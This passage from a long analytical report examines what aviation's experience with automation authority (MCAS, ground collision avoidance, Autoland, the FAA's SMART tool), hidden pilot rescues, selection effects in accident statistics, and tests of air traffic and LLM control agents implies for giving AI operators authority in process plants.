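That conclusion doesn't follow, because investigators partly choose where to stop along an accident's chain of causes. Holbrook and colleagues note that some investigations trace causes back only until the resources for analysis run out. An inquiry into Three Mile Island with fewer resources could have stopped at "operator error", which would have been accurate but little help to anyone running a similar reactor. In aviation, the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, by a joint group of authorities, industry and researchers, states that current practices for investigating accidents aren't designed to diagnose underlying factors such as a company's culture or policies, partly because data on them are lacking.

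The 80% figure is the share of accidents in which investigators found human error. Pilots are at the controls on practically every airline flight, so a large share of accidents will involve something a pilot did, however good pilots are. To decide whether to automate, we need to know how many accidents there would have been if a machine had been flying, and a count of human errors can't tell us that. Operators also have to handle situations that designers didn't foresee, as Holbrook and colleagues point out, so some of what is recorded as human error is really a gap in the design.

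An AI that never made the Three Mile Island crew's mistakes would prevent some accidents. But replacing human operators would also remove whatever protection they provide the rest of the time.

### Counting what people prevent

NASA's researchers have tried to put a number on that for pilots. In what he calls a thought experiment, Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, starts with 244 million departures of jets worldwide between 2007 and 2016, of which 388 ended in accidents. He takes human error to have played a part in 80% of the accidents, which makes 310. He also takes it that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of the flights that don't end in an accident, which makes about 48.8 million. Dividing one by the other gives

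$$\frac{0.20\times 243{,}999{,}612}{0.80\times 388}\approx\frac{48.8\ \text{million}}{310}\approx 157{,}000.$$

In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for a pilots' union magazine, the NASA team puts it more strongly. Pilots, it says, intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every time a human error contributed to an accident. (A later retelling by Butler, in *Embry-Riddle President Puts Forward New Approach to Resilient Performance in Aviation Safety*, has 266 million flights, but a fifth of that would be 53 million, so Holbrook's 244 million must be the figure behind the ratio.)

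Some inputs, such as the figure for human error, hardly affect the ratio. The published range is 70% to 80%, and using 70% would raise the ratio to about 180,000. The 20% figure matters more, and it comes from the PARC/CAST group. ALPA traces it to audits in which trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights, but Holbrook applies it to every jet flight in the world over ten years. If the observed airlines had older aircraft than average, or observers who noted smaller faults, the true figure could be quite different.

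The ratio is also lopsided because it counts every malfunction that pilots managed, however minor, but only the errors that ended in an accident. Pilots make plenty of errors on flights that land safely, and the same kind of audit records those too. On the other hand, Holbrook's 48.8 million understates how many problems pilots handle, because it includes only aircraft malfunctions and not, for example, the storms they steer round or the conflicts with other traffic they notice.

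Above all, managing a malfunction isn't the same as preventing an accident. Imagine an automatic pilot that makes none of the errors behind the 310 accidents but mishandles a fraction $f$ of the malfunctions. If a fraction $q$ of the mishandled ones end in an accident, the automatic pilot breaks even with people when

$$48.8\ \text{million}\times f\times q=310.$$

If every mishandled malfunction led to an accident ($q=1$), the automatic pilot could mishandle at most one malfunction in 157,000 and still be as safe as human pilots. If one in a thousand did ($q=0.001$), it could mishandle one in 157. The case for keeping pilots looks overwhelming at $q=1$ but fairly ordinary at $q=0.001$. The true value of $q$ is very hard to measure because crews intervene when malfunctions occur.

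The estimate shows that the 80% figure on its own leaves out a great deal of the work pilots do, though it doesn't show that they prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they contribute to. Without using that ratio, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also found that pilots frequently reduce risks and that the aviation system is designed to rely on them to do so. But it found that pilots may respond less well to failures when they don't know the systems well enough, particularly when no checklist fits. In process plants, faults of this kind are also the hardest to handle automatically.

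### The missing record of rescues

Accident files include all the losses but leave out the flights that came through safely. Holbrook and colleagues explain this gap in safety data with a Second World War example in which the losses were missing instead. The Allies plotted the bullet holes on aircraft that had come back from missions, meaning to armour the places with the most holes. Abraham Wald saw that they should armour the places with none, because aircraft hit there had not returned.

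Safety records unintentionally leave out much of what operators do well. Reporting systems collect events that reduced safety. Pilots and controllers told the NASA team that they didn't think adapting to everyday disturbances was worth reporting, because it was expected of them. When an observer does note something a crew did well, it usually goes into free text, while errors get detailed codes that a computer can count. Such adaptation seems to be common, however. In a survey that Holbrook reports, 92% of airport tower controllers said that at least once a day they showed resilience, meaning that they adjusted to keep operations going. The controllers were describing themselves in flattering terms, so the true figure may be lower.

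Even a complete log would need careful interpretation. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% fully kept to the published height and route on arrival. Some pilots may have departed from them to avoid storms, and others through carelessness. An evaluator who counted every departure from procedure as an error would fail nearly nine out of ten arrivals, and an AI that followed the procedures exactly would score far better than the pilots without necessarily being safer.

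Some rescues can be found in ordinary recordings. Holbrook's team took data from 1,000 flights, half of which had been going too fast at 1,000 feet during descent. An algorithm identified readings that tended to precede the excess speed. The team then looked for flights with the same warning signs but no excess speed, and found cases in which the pilot had acted in time, for example by slowing the descent. A refinery could similarly search its stored readings for pressures that began to climb towards a trip and fell back after an operator intervened. Fettrow, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study*, have published simulator recordings for studying how airline pilots adapt. NASA's *Uncovering Resilient Behavior* describes a search for such adaptation in pilots' and controllers' incident reports.

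A comparison between operators and an AI can be misleading if the plant records only the upsets its operators handle badly. Suppose the operators meet 100 upsets and handle 99 of them, and the incident file contains only the one they got wrong. An engineer tests an AI operator on that case and it succeeds, so the AI looks better. But if it would have handled only 95 of the other 99, it would fail four times in 100 where the operators failed once. Cases from accident reports are good hard tests for an AI, but they can't show how reliable operators are, because the operators failed in all of them. The engineer also needs records of the other 99 upsets, which a plant may have to start keeping.

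## What has aviation learned from giving automation authority?

Airline pilots have shared control with automation for longer than operators at any process plant have shared it with AI. Some aircraft systems only warn the pilots, others move the controls, and a few can overrule the crew. Their results have varied widely, and much of the variation comes from how much authority designers gave each system and when the system could use it.

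### A falling accident rate

Airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. Eight were fatal. Between 2021 and 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016.

Manufacturers' figures cover only jets and are lower. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the fatal accident rate at 0.39 per million flights in 2005 and 0.09 in 2025. The 2025 figure leaves out Air India 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 241 people on board, because investigators have not yet classified the cause. Including it would raise the rate to about 0.11. A single year's rate depends on three or four crashes, so the trend over decades is more informative. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane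 Accidents* (2026), which also leaves out Air India 171, reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between the last two decades.

Automation has probably helped make flying safer. Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays, better navigation and systems that warn pilots of high ground ahead. Fatal accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer in that generation than in the one before. The fourth, from 1988, put computers between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. These computers can refuse a command that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, which engineers call flight envelope protection. The rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight was 91% lower than in the third generation. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports no such accidents in fourth-generation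 aircraft in the past decade.

The 87% improvement came largely from giving pilots better information, such as terrain warnings, which leave the pilot to pull up. The 91% figure is better evidence for letting a computer overrule people, but Airbus's definition of loss of control excludes accidents due mainly to a failed or badly designed system, so crashes caused by automation may not count. For example, an automatic system pushed the nose down in the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which Boeing's summary classes as a system failure. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation, so the crash makes the older, less automated generation look worse. The company also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

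Regulation, training and safety culture also improved over the same decades, and Airbus itself credits them as well as technology. In the 1980s airlines made teamwork training standard for crews, and later adopted formal systems for managing risk.

Differences between airlines also suggest that the aircraft are only part of the explanation. Over the five years to 2025, African carriers had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights, according to IATA, while North Asian carriers had 0.14. Airlines in both regions buy jets from the same few manufacturers, though the age of their fleets may account for some of the gap. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and airlines not on it had 2.55. A refinery that bought the same AI operator as a well-run competitor could not assume it would get the same safety record.

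### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they tend to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

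On October 29, 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft left the runway at Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning that the wing was about to lose lift. The two pilots' speed and height displays also disagreed, so the crew were already dealing with several problems when they raised the flaps and MCAS became active.

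MCAS responded to the false reading by moving the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. The captain interrupted it by pressing a switch on his control column to bring the nose back up. But MCAS was designed to restart five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the reading was still high. Because the sensor was faulty, the reading stayed high, and the cycle repeated more than 20 times. The captain's corrections kept up with MCAS, but he then passed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The nose-down movement built up until neither pilot could hold the aircraft level by pulling on the column. It dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

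Boeing had limited each movement of the stabilizer but not the total. If the crew take back $c_i$ degrees after the $i$th movement, the stabilizer ends up

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(2.5^\circ-c_i\right)$$

further nose-down than it started. A crew whose corrections each fell half a degree short would be 5 degrees out after ten rounds, roughly the stabilizer's whole range in that direction. The same mistake is easy to make in a plant. An engineer might let an AI operator move the outlet valve on the gas vessel by no more than 5% at a time, which sounds cautious, but twenty such moves would take the valve from open to shut.

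The same aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before. That crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, saved it by using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moved the stabilizer. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's written report mentioned neither the shaking control column nor the switches. The next crew therefore took over an aircraft with a dangerous fault and no record of the remedy, and this omission may have cost lives.

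Knowing about the switches wasn't always enough. On March 10, 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the stabilizer's hand wheel too hard to turn. They apparently reconnected the electric motor to get the nose up, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

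Boeing counted on pilots to protect against a failure of MCAS, but it left the system out of their manuals and did not tell them it existed. Its safety analysis assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement and respond within about four seconds. A 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee revealed that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

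Boeing's redesign kept MCAS but cut its authority. The system now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts once for each high reading rather than repeatedly, and a pilot can always overcome its stabilizer movement with the control column alone.

### Acting only when a crash is imminent

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has more authority than MCAS had in one respect, because it takes the controls from the pilot altogether, though only for a few seconds. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. A computer continually predicts the path the jet would follow if an automatic recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The system does nothing until the path is about to come within a set margin of the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns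 control to the pilot.

A simplified calculation shows why it can't just warn the pilot. The height a jet loses while pulling out of a dive is roughly

$$h\approx\frac{v^2}{g\,(n-1)}\,(1-\cos\gamma),$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\gamma$ the angle of the dive, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $n$ the pull as a multiple of gravity. At 300 metres per second, 50 degrees nose-down and $n=5$, the jet needs about 820 metres to pull out. It also loses 230 metres for every second that passes before the pull begins. If a pilot needed three seconds to react, a warning would have to come almost 700 metres higher than the automatic recovery. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a warning that early would go off constantly, and they would learn to ignore it or turn it off. The developers ranked their requirements with this in mind. The system had to do no harm first and stay out of the pilot's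 way second, and preventing collisions came third.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn. His F-16 dived at supersonic speed while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and the system pulled the jet out. By the middle of 2019 Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, had counted seven F-16s and eight pilots saved, and the total has grown since. (Some F-16s carry two people.)

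These figures are much better evidence than the estimates of how many accidents pilots prevent, because the collision system waits until a crash is almost certain and the jet's own data show where it was heading. Waiting also means the system has to recognise only one danger and perform only one manoeuvre. It can't help with an engine failure or a fire.

The closest equivalent in a plant is the safety shutdown system. A fighter can resume its flight seconds after the recovery, but a refinery unit may take days to restart. Plant managers therefore have more reason to resent an unnecessary shutdown, and are more tempted to bypass the system.

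### Landing without a pilot

Garmin's Autoland takes over the whole flight in small aircraft, many of which fly with a single pilot. It starts when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot may be unable to fly. It chooses an airport based on runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, reports its actions to air traffic control, lands, brakes and stops the engines.

Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air that had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. When the cabin lost pressure, Autoland engaged by itself, broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the plane at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Early news reports repeated the claim of incapacitation, but the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said it was wrong. According to the company, both pilots had put on oxygen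 masks and could have taken back control, but chose to let the system continue while they monitored it. The company cited the mountains, the icing conditions, the unexplained loss of pressure, and the emergency system's all-or-nothing design, which meant the crew couldn't use some of its functions while flying the plane themselves.

Autoland therefore completed a real emergency landing in difficult conditions, but it has not yet been proven in service with an unconscious pilot. One landing is also too little evidence to estimate how often it would fail.

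When nobody on board can fly, Autoland doesn't have to be as good as a pilot. Without it, the plane would almost certainly crash, so even if it failed one time in ten, it would still save most of the people who used it. A system with that failure rate would be far too unreliable to replace two healthy pilots. Plant managers could use the same reasoning for an AI operator whose only authority was to start a safe shutdown if the control room stopped responding. They would need much weaker evidence to give it that authority than to let it replace an alert crew.

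### An AI tool for air traffic managers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has given its newest AI tool almost no authority. It launched the tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), around three Washington-area airports on September 21, 2026. Air Space Intelligence supplies it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART predicts congestion from some 200 streams of data, such as weather, flight paths and staffing, and is meant to reduce delays and cancellations rather than improve safety.

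A recommendation goes through several people before it affects a flight. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington analyse the output and send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's command center in Virginia, which passes them to the local facilities. Managers there can decline them. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told NPR in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision". Controllers still keep the aircraft apart, and researchers have so far tested AI agents on that job in simulated exams.

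The tool could still affect safety indirectly, because a poor forecast that sent too many flights through one area would give the controllers there more work. Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of the three airports, said the FAA was using his constituents as guinea pigs. The controllers' union was more measured. It said in WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it couldn't judge SMART's effect on controllers because it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool.

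On November 10 the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its regional centers for high-altitude traffic. By then the system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes each. That is fewer than four flights a day, which is little experience for a national system. In October more than two dozen members of Congress had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before going nationwide. If the 90 days began at the launch, the expansion came 40 days before they ended. AVweb notes that the FAA's announcement didn't answer the questions about testing and training, although Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that officials said phased testing, training and assessments came first.

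Three days later, on November 13, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. People quickly suspected the new AI. Air Space Intelligence said the same day that the stop was "not based on or a result of the SMART system", according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The company had an interest in saying so, but investigators' later findings support the claim. The FAA found that 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed old network equipment and disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centers, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026).

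The exact cause is still disputed. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and the router maker Cisco say the two types can work together if the contractor integrates them properly. The FAA's administrator told Congress that a technician was connecting a router to a fiber-optic line without realising it had a fault. None of these accounts involves SMART.

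SMART was fairly easy to clear because it advises people and doesn't control the network. If an AI operator could change settings throughout a refinery, its supplier's denial would be much less convincing, and the plant would need its own log of every command to find out whether the AI had caused an upset.

### What carries over to learned systems

The four systems differ mainly in when they can act and how far:

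| System | When it acts | What it can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS, original design | One sensor reads high, in manual flight with flaps up | Push the nose down, repeatedly | Counter it for a few seconds, or cut electric power to the stabilizer |
| Ground collision avoidance | A crash is seconds away | Fly one recovery manoeuvre | Override it |
| Autoland | Someone presses a button, or the system detects an emergency | Fly and land the aircraft | Take the controls back |
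| SMART | Continuously | Recommend routes and departure times | Decline the recommendation |

MCAS, the collision system and Autoland are conventional software that follows rules engineers wrote. SMART uses machine learning to make its forecasts, but it has the least authority of the four. Aviation's long record of trusting automation with the controls therefore comes from conventional software rather than learned systems.

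Some of aviation's lessons don't depend on how the software works. MCAS did what Boeing had specified, and a trained neural network with the same single sensor and the same ability to activate repeatedly could have crashed the same aircraft. A plant can require an AI operator to check a reading against a second instrument before acting on it, and can limit how far the AI moves a valve in an hour as well as in each step. Ordinary code can enforce both rules, so engineers can test them fully even if they can't fully test the AI. Human operators also need to know what the AI can do and have a way to stop it that still works late in an upset, when the hand wheel may have become too hard to turn.

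The record of testing transfers less well to LLM agents. An engineer can use the speed, dive angle and map to work out exactly when the collision system should act, then check whether it does. Engineers have no formula for when an LLM agent should conclude that a pressure sensor is wrong. Hundreds of successful recoveries in test flights are good evidence that the collision system is reliable, because it has only one manoeuvre. An agent might answer the next question differently, so hundreds of correct diagnoses would be much weaker evidence.

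### Who flies the difficult hours

Accident statistics also make automation look safer than it is when they don't account for which parts of a flight it handles. Boeing estimates that cruising takes up 57% of a 90-minute flight, yet only 10% of fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025 happened in cruise. Landing takes up 1% of the flight but accounted for 35% of fatal accidents. That makes landing about 200 times as dangerous per minute, though the ratio is rough because there were only 31 fatal accidents. Autopilots do most of the cruising, and pilots make most landings by hand. Dividing accidents by hours flown would therefore make autopilots look much safer than pilots, even if they were no better at any part of the flight.

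Autopilots also hand over some of the worst moments, as on Air France 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. This is a selection effect. The cases each party handles aren't a fair sample of all cases, so their failure rates aren't comparable. In the following invented figures, a "failure" is any serious mishandling:

| | Easy hours | Failures | Hard hours | Failures | Failures per 100,000 hours overall |
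|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 990,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 20 | 11.9 |
| Pilots | 20,000 | 1 | 80,000 | 80 | 81 |

On the overall rate, automation looks almost seven times as safe as the pilots. But it fails 10 times per 100,000 easy hours against the pilots' 5, and 200 times per 100,000 hard hours against their 100. It is twice as bad at both. The overall rate $R$ hides this because it weights each rate by the share of hours spent in those conditions:

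$$R=w_{\text{easy}}\,r_{\text{easy}}+w_{\text{hard}}\,r_{\text{hard}}.$$

For automation this is $0.99\times10+0.01\times200=11.9$, and for the pilots it is $0.2\times5+0.8\times100=81$. If an airline read only the last column and gave the pilots' hours to the automation, it would get 162 failures in those hours instead of 81. An airline considering a smaller crew would most need the failure rates for hard hours.

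Selection can also make automation look worse than it is. The F-16's collision-avoidance system takes control only when the jet is about to hit the ground, and only for a few seconds at a time. Its crash rate per hour of control could therefore be very high even if it had only ever saved lives.

Sorting hours into easy and hard helps, but someone has to classify them before knowing how they turned out. Otherwise an hour tends to count as hard because it went badly. It is also not obvious whether to attribute a failure to the automation or to the person who has just taken over from it. Boeing's list for 2025 includes a United Airlines 787 that had "altitude excursions after autopilot disconnection" in cruise, with one serious injury. Classifying failures by who was flying at the time might attribute this one to the pilots, although the trouble may have begun while the autopilot was still in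 control. A plant that compares an AI operator with its staff should record each time control returns to a person, what state the plant was in then, and what happened over the next hour or so.

The 100% reliability claimed for the AI at Yokkaichi may cover only the hours when it stayed in control. Logging each return of control to the operators wouldn't entirely solve this problem. If the operators take over whenever conditions become difficult, the AI has no record in those conditions, and the plant can find out how it would handle them only by testing it.

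## How do AI agents perform on operators' tasks in tests?

The test closest to a human operator's exam comes from air traffic control. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's leading provider of air traffic services. The partners built a digital twin of UK airspace and used it to give two experimental agents the simulator exam that NATS trainee controllers take, and neither passed. Agents in plant simulators have scored much better, but their tasks left out a lot of what operators do.

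### An exam for air traffic agents

New trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course. Besides attending classes, they direct traffic in about 30 practice exercises set in a fictional airspace called Medway, while a staff member plays the pilots over the radio. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the course for AI agents and called it Machine Basic Training. They held workshops for a year with working controllers and instructors to decide what an agent should have to do.

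Agents can run the practice exercises as often as their developers like. The exam is three more 30-minute exercises that neither agents nor trainees see beforehand. An instructor watches each run, writes a report and grades every skill as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and decides whether the candidate is satisfactory in each skill. There is no fixed pass mark, but the candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill to pass. An isolated slip probably won't fail a candidate, but a repeated one may.

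The agents' exam covers four skills. Safety means keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Controlling is the technique of directing aircraft to turn, climb and descend, and planning means working out early how their paths will interact. Coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height.

Trainees must also pass in communication and in human factors, such as how well they recover from a mistake, but Carvell and colleagues did not test their agents on either. The agents send instructions straight to the simulator, whereas a trainee has to say them clearly over a busy radio frequency. The software also fills in the agreements with neighbouring sectors and keeps the record of instructions up to date. The agents' exam was therefore easier than the trainees', and passing it would have shown only that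 they matched a beginner in part of the job.

One of the two agents, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments. It has one set of rules for keeping aircraft apart and another for shortening their routes and getting them up to cruising height sooner. The other agent, Falcon, searches for a good plan by trying many variations of each aircraft's route, which it represents as a series of points and heights. It scores the variations for safety and efficiency, then focuses the next round on variations similar to those that scored well. Neither agent is a language model or was trained by reinforcement learning, so their grades are weak evidence about agents of those kinds.

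### No collisions, but no pass

Both agents took the exam in January 2025. The developers then revised Hawk's rules, and it took the exam again in August. In the table, a pass means that the assessor found the agent satisfactory in that skill:

| Attempt | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
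| Hawk, August | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Hawk's coordination problems in January involved three aircraft that left the sector at the wrong height, one of them so far off that it involved two other sectors. The developers gave exit heights more priority, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed height. They also changed the rules so that Hawk would detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position ahead of time, which fixed the short-term planning that the assessor had criticised.

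This is quick progress, but the results may overstate it. Carvell and colleagues describe a single set of three exam exercises, so Hawk apparently did the same ones twice, and between the two attempts its developers had detailed reports on where it went wrong. A new set of exercises would have better tested whether Hawk had improved in general or only on those three.

The safety grades are more surprising, because the assessor noted that Falcon had kept aircraft far enough apart in every exercise. According to the paper's undated comments on Hawk, it also kept aircraft apart throughout, but it gave one unsafe instruction and failed six times to *ensure* separation. The course teaches controllers to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions followed.

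Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 32,000 feet, and a second, at 27,000 feet, needs to climb above it. Their paths will cross in three minutes. If the second aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be 1,000 feet above the first when they cross, but at 1,700 feet a minute it will be only 100 feet above. A trainee controller learns to clear the second aircraft to 31,000 feet and let it go higher only after the paths have crossed, so that a slow climb, a late response from the pilot or a broken radio does no harm.

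Both agents would have received full marks for safety in these runs if the test had counted only losses of separation. The same could happen in a plant. An agent that let the gas vessel drift up to 11.9 bar every afternoon would never trigger the shutdown at 12 bar, so it would get a perfect score on a measure based on shutdowns. Detecting the lost margin takes an experienced person or a very carefully designed measure.

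Expert graders have their own biases, though. Falcon lost marks for controlling partly because it looks for highly optimised routes, which instructors don't recognise as the orderly techniques they teach. Even if an unfamiliar route is safe, a colleague who takes over the traffic has to understand quickly what the agent was trying to do. At Yokkaichi, operators wondered whether to stop the AI because it used the valves in unexpected ways. It seems reasonable for an agent to lose marks for being hard to follow, but it would help to grade that separately from how well it controls the traffic.

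Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agree with one another. They replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each one independently. Kendall's $W$, which is 0 if graders rank the runs with no agreement at all and 1 if they rank them identically, came to 0.64. The average correlation between pairs of instructors was 0.59. These are practically one result expressed in two ways, since for $m$ graders

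$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1},$$

which gives 0.58 for seven graders and $W=0.64$. The agreement is far better than chance, as the team showed by shuffling the grades at random many times. They call it strong, but "moderate" might be fairer, and an agent near the borderline could pass or fail depending on who was watching.

The instructors agreed with one another as closely when judging agents as when judging trainees. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that they all judged machines more harshly than people.

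The paper says trainees are expected to get mostly full marks, a standard the agents missed, but it doesn't give the trainees' grades or say how often they miss it too. The 19 runs replayed to check the examiners included both trainees and agents, all graded by the same instructors, so publishing each group's average grade would allow a comparison between them.

Time limits also affected the results. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview in the magazine of the air traffic trade body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS says that the developers of one agent, which he doesn't name, had to restrict how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up with the exam. It then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed. Cannon considers the method sound and blames a shortage of processing power. He may be right, and faster code may fix the problem. But controllers have to make decisions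 while aircraft keep moving, so an agent that plans well only when it has plenty of time can't yet do the job.

### The trial on live traffic

Bluebird's researchers next wanted to run an agent in shadow mode, on live data while people stay in control. Karp and Iannotta describe the plan for 2026 in the magazine *Aerospace America*. An agent would receive the same information about real flights as the controllers at Swanwick, in southern England, and send its instructions to simulated copies of the aircraft. The researchers would then compare its performance with the controllers'.

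There appears to be no public report that this trial has taken place. The team originally expected to have the equipment for the live data in place by Easter 2025. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues) still described the trial as an aim and the live data feed as under development. A March copy of NATS's web page on the project has no trial results either.

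*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study set in a "plausible near-future scenario", in which an agent has completed Machine Basic Training and is entering a supervised trial on live traffic. Neither agent in Carvell and colleagues' results had reached that stage.

The team has run an agent on recorded air traffic. According to Karp and Iannotta, the agent directed flights between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London, while human controllers directed those in the layer above and then commented on its work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but that is hard to assess without grades.

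Even a live trial would leave some doubt. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller left alone, the simulated traffic no longer matches the real traffic, and the agent and the controller are working on different problems. The researchers could reset the simulation to the real positions every few minutes, but then they would never see how the agent's longer plans turned out. Live data can show what the agent would do next in a real situation, but the researchers would have to rely on the simulation for what would have happened afterwards, which makes the simulation's accuracy more important.

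*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) states that live use would require substantial technical and regulatory work beyond the project's immediate scope. NATS (2026) reports that it used BLADE, a platform that grew out of Bluebird, to assess trainee controllers in autumn 2025. Because people and agents are now tested on related software, it should be easier to give both the same exercises.

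### Language models and two small heaters

LLM studies for process plants start with much smaller tasks. Before building OperAItor, Vyas and Mercangöz tested language models on a pair of laboratory heaters (*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, 2025). The LLM chose the power for each heater, aiming to hold their average temperature at a set value while a fan blew on one of them. Other agents checked its choices and sent bad ones back for another try.

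The comparison was with a PID controller, which adds to the proportional-integral law a third term for how fast the error is changing. Vyas and Mercangöz measured the average error over time,

$$E=\frac{\sum_i |T_i-T_{\text{set}}|\,\Delta t_i}{\sum_i \Delta t_i},$$

where $T_i$ is the average temperature of the heaters during an interval of length $\Delta t_i$, and $T_{\text{set}}$ is the target. The conventional controller won every time. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an error 35% larger. In simulation the gap was wider:

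| Controller, in simulation | Average error, with PID = 1 |
|---|---|
| PID | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 9.0 |
| LLaMA-3 (8b) | 10.1 |

The abstract describes the performance as similar to PID control, which is generous given that the error was three times as large. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o, a newer and generally stronger model. The paper gives one figure for each model and no measure of how much it would vary between runs, so the ranking of the LLMs may be partly luck.

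Delay was a serious problem on the real heaters. The LLM took 34 seconds on average to settle on a command, and up to 73. Each command was meant to set the heaters' power for the next 30 seconds, so the average command was out of date before it arrived. While the LLM worked on a correction, the heaters kept running on the previous command. The new readings then no longer matched its prediction, so it had to make more corrections, which added to the delay. Vyas and Mercangöz avoided this in simulation by pausing the heaters for a fixed planning interval, which no real plant can do.

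Some of the mistakes were elementary physics. In one case the LLM gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In others it ignored the heat that escapes to the room. How much this matters follows from the heat balance,

$$\Delta T\approx\frac{(Q-Q_{\text{loss}})\,t}{C},$$

where $Q$ is the heater's power, $Q_{\text{loss}}$ the heat lost each second, $t$ the time and $C$ the energy needed to warm the heater by one degree. The study's heaters need 2 joules per degree. At 12.5 degrees above room temperature, they lose about 0.23 watts. With 0.28 watts of power, a heater warms by about 0.7 degrees in 30 seconds, but anyone who forgot the losses would predict 4.2. In the study's own comparison, the LLM's prediction was 0.09 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.31 too high after 30, about what one would expect from this mistake.

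Newer models would surely do the arithmetic better than these old ones, but an LLM still wouldn't be the right choice for this job, because a PID controller is accurate, nearly instantaneous and practically free to run. Vyas and Mercangöz reach much the same conclusion, and suggest that LLMs start in an advisory role above the ordinary control loops.

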